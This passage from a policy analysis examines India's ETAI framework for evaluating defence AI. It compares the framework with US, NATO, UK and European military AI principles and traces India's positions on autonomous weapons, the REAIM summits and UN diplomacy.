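Pandit, writing for the legal website Mondaq, likewise blames weak implementation on poor coordination and a lack of legal enforceability. He discusses remedies including a Defence AI Regulatory Authority, compulsory ethical assessments and the use of AIRAWAT, a government AI computing platform, for secure military testing. A regulator outside DRDO would solve a real problem, because the laboratory that wrote ETAI and the laboratories that build AI all belong to DRDO. But it would need security-cleared specialists, who may be scarce in India, and it could slow purchases that the ministry is trying to speed up. Compulsory assessments under the existing purchasing rules would be quicker to arrange, though less independent.

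Poor coordination is a common complaint. Gowri writes that defence and intelligence organisations each develop AI on their own, and JSA lists coordination between agencies among the obstacles, along with limited computing power and data. The Sarvam agreement partly addresses the lack of coordination by giving the services common models. It would make sense for them to evaluate those models with the same tests.

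Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas makes the more technical criticism that Indian rules concentrate on cybersecurity and leave the model itself unexamined. The firm proposes defence benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, covering international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), Indian law on matters such as privacy and crime, and the model's accuracy and fairness. It concedes that benchmarks cannot replace a full attempt to break the finished system, and that developers may train a model to do well on the test and little else.

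The firm's chapter on defence never mentions ETAI, even though the framework exists to examine the model and its first principle is reliability and robustness. The firm's lawyers surveyed India's defence AI rules 16 months after ETAI's launch and either missed the framework or did not think it belonged among them. They do count the civilian *India AI Governance Guidelines* as applying to defence. That would add the principle of accountability, which ETAI's headings leave out, but the guidelines are voluntary, like ETAI.

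The Defence Ministry and the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, a government-funded think tank, carried out a study of autonomous weapons that officials discussed at a seminar in January 2025. The study did not assess ETAI, but it gives some context. According to The Hindu's *MoD study on AI-powered weapons highlights gap between India's aspirations and capabilities*, it identified a gap between the country's aspirations and its defence industry's current capabilities. Samir Kumar Sinha, the ministry's director general for acquisition, said that Indian manufacturers were at an early stage of putting AI into military platforms and that foreign export controls on components made the work harder. He also said that military AI must follow clear norms and principles. An industry still learning to build these systems will probably also be short of people who can test them,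 and evaluators will have to compete with companies to hire them.

There is very little independent assessment of ETAI itself. Most of the commentary comes from lawyers and think-tank researchers, none of whom describes using the framework or interviewing anyone who has. Nobody has published an evaluation done under ETAI, even in redacted form, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework has ever led a developer to change a product.

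## ETAI beside foreign military AI principles and in India's diplomacy

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. NATO agreed on six in October 2021, and the UK Ministry of Defence published five in June 2022. According to the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, an advisory board spent 15 months on the American principles and consulted AI experts, military leaders and the public. DRDO has not said whom the Scientific Analysis Group consulted about ETAI.

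The table groups the headings by subject, so a broad heading can appear twice. The American "reliable", for instance, also covers safety and security.

| Subject | ETAI (2024) | United States (2020) | NATO (2021) | United Kingdom (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable performance | Reliability and robustness | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
| Accidents and attacks | Safety and security | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
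| Understanding the system | Transparency | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
| Unequal treatment | Fairness | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| Personal data | Privacy | No heading | No heading | No heading |
| Human responsibility | No heading | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
| Stopping a system | No heading | Governable | Governability | No heading |
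| Compliance with law | No heading | No heading | Lawfulness | No heading |
| Effects on people | No heading | No heading | No heading | Human-centricity |

Anyone who lists the ways an AI system can go wrong will probably include unreliability and bias, so the overlap in the first four subjects does not show that DRDO borrowed from abroad.

### The standing of the foreign lists in 2026

The American principles are still in force, but the department's leaders now have other priorities. In 2023 the Department of Defense required AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the principles. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, as the Trump administration calls the defence secretary, ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). The secretary wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", and set up a board that meets monthly and can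 waive requirements not set by statute. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers cannot forbid lawful military applications. The department must also bring its existing AI policy into line with the new strategy, which does not mention or repeal the 2020 principles.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which applies the principles to weapons, may change too. President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite it in June 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

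In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, still treated the 2020 list of principles as current. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme exists to put those principles into practice and has problems with collaboration and staffing. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in the same month the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

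A published list of principles can also be poorly enforced, so India is not unusual if few people are checking its systems against ETAI. But outsiders know about the empty American posts, unlike any similar gap in India, because public auditors counted them.

NATO revised its principles in July 2024. The British ministry followed its list with a directive, Joint Service Publication 936, whose current version dates from November 2024, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site.

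### Responsibility, the off switch and privacy

All three foreign lists have a heading for human responsibility. American personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. NATO has nearly the same wording, and the British directive calls for "appropriate human oversight". "Appropriate" is vague, and none of these phrases makes clear whether an officer who approves a strike every minute on a computer's recommendation is exercising enough judgement. ETAI's lack of such a heading therefore matters less than it appears from the table, though a heading would at least give a lawyer or an evaluator something to cite.

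Governability is largely a property of the machine, whereas responsibility belongs to people. The Pentagon promises to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate when they act in unintended ways. An evaluator can test this, for example by pressing the abort control during 100 trial flights, jamming the radio in some of them, and counting how often the drone breaks off in time.

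ETAI's unpublished criteria may include such a test under safety. The British list has no separate heading for governability either, so the lack of one in ETAI is weak evidence that DRDO overlooked it. But safety does not necessarily include an off switch. For example, a drone may return to base when it loses contact but give its operator no way to call off an attack while the link is working.

South Asia Monitor's *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* describes ETAI as an attempt to "operationalize the principle of human control rather than simply assert it". Whether this is accurate depends on the framework's unpublished criteria, since none of its headings mentions human control.

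Privacy is the only subject that has a heading in ETAI but not in the other sets of principles. Western forces may still protect privacy, since laws and other regulations can also cover personal data. Indian diplomats have not emphasised ETAI's privacy heading. When India (2026) described the framework to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that February, its statement mentioned five principles but named only reliability and robustness, safety and security, and transparency.

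### What Europe has published

The European Defence Agency, an EU body that supports military cooperation, has published much more. In May 2025, one of its working groups issued an annex that defines dozens of properties of trustworthy military AI and suggests how to measure many of them. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain the performance its developers intended "under any circumstances". It suggests measuring this by recording delays, errors and deviations, deliberately introducing faults and simulating attacks.

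No system could meet that definition if it were taken literally. The vehicle classifier in the earlier example found 95 per cent of hostile vehicles without camouflage and 60 per cent with it, so it would fail. A much better classifier that dropped by only two percentage points would also fail. The annex gives no pass mark for robustness, so a buyer would have to decide which circumstances count and how large a drop is tolerable.

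Its entry for reliability is more useful because it breaks the property into five tests. For a detector trained on images of the Rajasthan desert, they would look like this:

1. The evaluator measures performance on new desert images similar to the training data.
2. The evaluator then tries images with some variation, such as the same desert in a dust storm.
3. Given pictures of snow in Ladakh, the detector should recognise that they are unlike anything in its training data, instead of guessing.
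4. Its stated confidence should match its results. If it labels 200 vehicles hostile with 80 per cent confidence each, about 160 should be hostile.
5. Finally, the evaluator alters images on purpose to make the detector fail.

A supplier could start work from this without knowing the pass mark. Some other entries include a formula. Availability, for example, is the share of time a system is usable, calculated as the average time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the average time to recovery. A system that runs for 190 hours on average before failing and takes an average of 10 hours to restore is available 95 per cent of the time.

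The annex is uneven, however. It lists "None" under metrics for autonomy, certification and protection against reverse engineering, and its advice on scoring transparency comes from a software company's blog. Because the annex is published, readers can see these weaknesses and object to them, an advantage ETAI lacks.

Secrecy is easier to justify for ETAI's pass marks than for its definitions and types of test, which DRDO could publish while keeping the pass marks secret. If Indian evaluators accepted a detector that misses one camouflaged truck in five, for example, that fact would be valuable to an enemy. An enemy would learn almost nothing from a definition of robustness, or from knowing that evaluators test detectors against camouflage.

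### India's position on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human involvement, although states have not agreed on an exact definition. States discuss these weapons mainly in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines. India chaired the group in 2017 and 2018, while the group was drawing up 11 guiding principles.

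India holds that international humanitarian law is sufficient to regulate lethal autonomous weapons. *India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bharadwaj and Bhatt, 2024) explains the argument that this law regulates the effects of weapons, whatever technology they use. Armies must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions before attacking, whether a soldier or a computer picks the target. States have also affirmed that human operators remain responsible, which in India's view weakens the case for new law.

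On this view, a binding treaty would be premature because states are still working out what an autonomous weapon is. India points to the draft convention on international terrorism that it proposed at the UN in 1996. States had still not adopted it in 2024 because they could not agree on a definition of terrorism. India would prefer a political declaration, which governments could carry out through national policies.

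India also wants any rules to cover uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Software that finds people in drone footage can help rescuers after a flood or help an army choose targets, and restrictions on the software would affect both. In its submission to the UN Secretary-General, India objected to "stigmatization of technology" and insisted on access to technology for development. It also supported the view that AI could improve compliance with the law of war.

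India also has a strategic interest, because it plans to build its own autonomous systems. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from the Manohar Parrikar Institute (IDSA), argues that India must protect its "technological independence and defence readiness" while upholding the law. This interest helps explain why India is in no hurry, though it does not make the legal argument wrong.

Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and Article 36, which campaign for a treaty, object mainly to the forum, an expert group that works by consensus, so any state developing autonomous weapons can block a binding agreement. Supporters of the group answer that a treaty without the major military powers would restrain only countries that do not have the weapons. Both points are sound, and the two sides disagree partly about whether a treaty that powerful states reject at first can put pressure on them later.

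One of the legal argument's own examples weakens it. Armies use lasers for many purposes, but a protocol to the Convention bans laser weapons meant to blind people. The protocol is a good precedent for regulating a use without banning a technology, but it doesn't support relying on general law alone, because states thought blinding lasers needed a specific prohibition.

The argument about definitions is also weaker than it seems, because negotiators could set different rules for different levels of autonomy without first agreeing on where "autonomous" begins. The European annex lists five levels for weapons, taken from academic work. At the third, a program selects targets and a human must approve each attack. At the fourth, the program attacks under the supervision of someone who can override it, and at the fifth it needs no further human involvement. Negotiators would still argue over the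 boundaries, since a supervisor has little chance to override an attack if the missile arrives in three seconds. But waiting for a perfect definition could take as long as the terrorism convention has.

India's confidence in existing law also makes evaluation more important. A commander can hardly take proper precautions without knowing how often a classifier mistakes a water tanker for a hostile truck. If ETAI reliably gave commanders such figures, it would support India's claim that armies can apply existing law to new weapons. Other governments cannot tell from ETAI's five headings whether it does this.

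In December 2023 India voted against a General Assembly resolution that asked the Secretary-General to gather views on autonomous weapons, arguing that it would duplicate the expert group's work. Bharadwaj and Bhatt find this preference for a single forum convincing, but the argument is weaker if the forum never reaches a conclusion. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the group was due to finish a set of elements for a possible agreement in September 2026, and a conference scheduled for that November was to decide the group's future.

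India has taken a similar line on emerging technology in general. In October 2025, it told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that fast-moving technologies are hard for governments to regulate jointly (India, 2025). It favoured flexible arrangements at several levels, including soft law (norms that are not legally binding). A national framework such as ETAI fits easily into such a system.

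### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to bring governments, companies and researchers together to discuss military uses of AI, not only autonomous weapons. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed a non-binding Blueprint for Action. India did not endorse it, but DRDO launched ETAI, India's own framework for responsible military AI, the following month.

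India has also not endorsed the outcome of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The Spanish government's list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 endorsing states, including Pakistan. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore institute, counted 40 in late February, so several states endorsed the text later, and India still could. The list does not show whether India attended. Eighty-five states did, so many countries besides India did not endorse the text, including the United States and China.

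The document's content hardly explains India's absence. REAIM (2026) begins by recognising that military AI can protect civilians and help armies comply with the law, much as India has argued. According to RSIS, the text also calls for national policies that guarantee human responsibility, but not for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. India, a nuclear power, might have resisted such an agreement. It has said that humans would decide whether to use its nuclear weapons, yet no nuclear-armed state voted for a 2025 General Assembly resolution on the risks of combining AI with such weapons.

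India's dislike of parallel forums is a more likely reason. At the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva on 15 June 2026, the Indian ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, warned of a "real risk of fragmentation" and competing rulebooks, NDTV reports. Singh said initiatives among smaller groups of states should strengthen the established processes, not replace them. India does cooperate with the countries behind REAIM. It co-sponsored the Geneva exchanges, which the Netherlands and South Korea convened with the UN's disarmament office.

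States that endorse the documents have a better claim to shape the next one, so India gives up some influence by staying out. The loss is modest while the documents are voluntary and their support is shrinking. Kenya will host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. India often speaks for developing countries on access to AI, so it may find a summit in Africa harder to ignore.

### ETAI at the United Nations

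India uses ETAI at the UN as evidence that it already takes military AI seriously, and as material for international rules. Its submission under resolution 79/239, the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, offers the five principles as a foundation for discussing how to "appropriately regulate" the technology's development, deployment and use. The submission calls human judgement and oversight "essential". In Geneva, Singh went further and said that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines". India held a side event there on the same day to present the framework.

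Other delegations can easily endorse reliability and fairness as principles, but would find it harder to agree on how reliable a targeting system must be. NDTV does not report whether the side event went into such detail. If India wants ETAI to influence foreign rules, it will have to show other governments more of the text than it has made public.

Indian statements have also described the state of the framework in different ways.

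| Date | Occasion | Status of the framework | Principles named |
|---|---|---|---|
| After December 2024 | Submission to the Secretary-General | "is developing" | All five |
| 24 September 2025 | Security Council | "has developed" | None |
| 24 February 2026 | Conference on Disarmament | "has developed" | Three |
| 15 June 2026 | Geneva exchanges | Developed, in NDTV's paraphrase | All five |
| 21 October 2026 | First Committee | "has developed" | Three, in IANS's paraphrase |

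George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, used the new wording more than a year before Kamaljeet Sehrawat's October 2026 statement. The IANS headline on Sehrawat's speech still describes India as "developing" safeguards, although the quotation beneath it describes the work as complete.

India wrote the submission after the launch, so the word "developing" does not fit the timeline. The document is labelled "Updated Version", so someone revised it and kept the word, which is slight evidence against loose drafting. "Developing" may also have meant putting the criteria into practice. The change of tense does not settle the question or show that DRDO finished a new version between the submission and September 2025.

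Indian officials have consistently presented the framework abroad as complete since then, although none of their statements mentions a system that evaluators have examined under ETAI. News Today's *India calls for human oversight as AI reshapes modern warfare* (2026) reports that India again appealed to the Security Council in November 2026 for human oversight, international law and respect for national sovereignty. Sovereignty here means that each country would judge its own weapons, and India's judgments would depend on ETAI or something like it.
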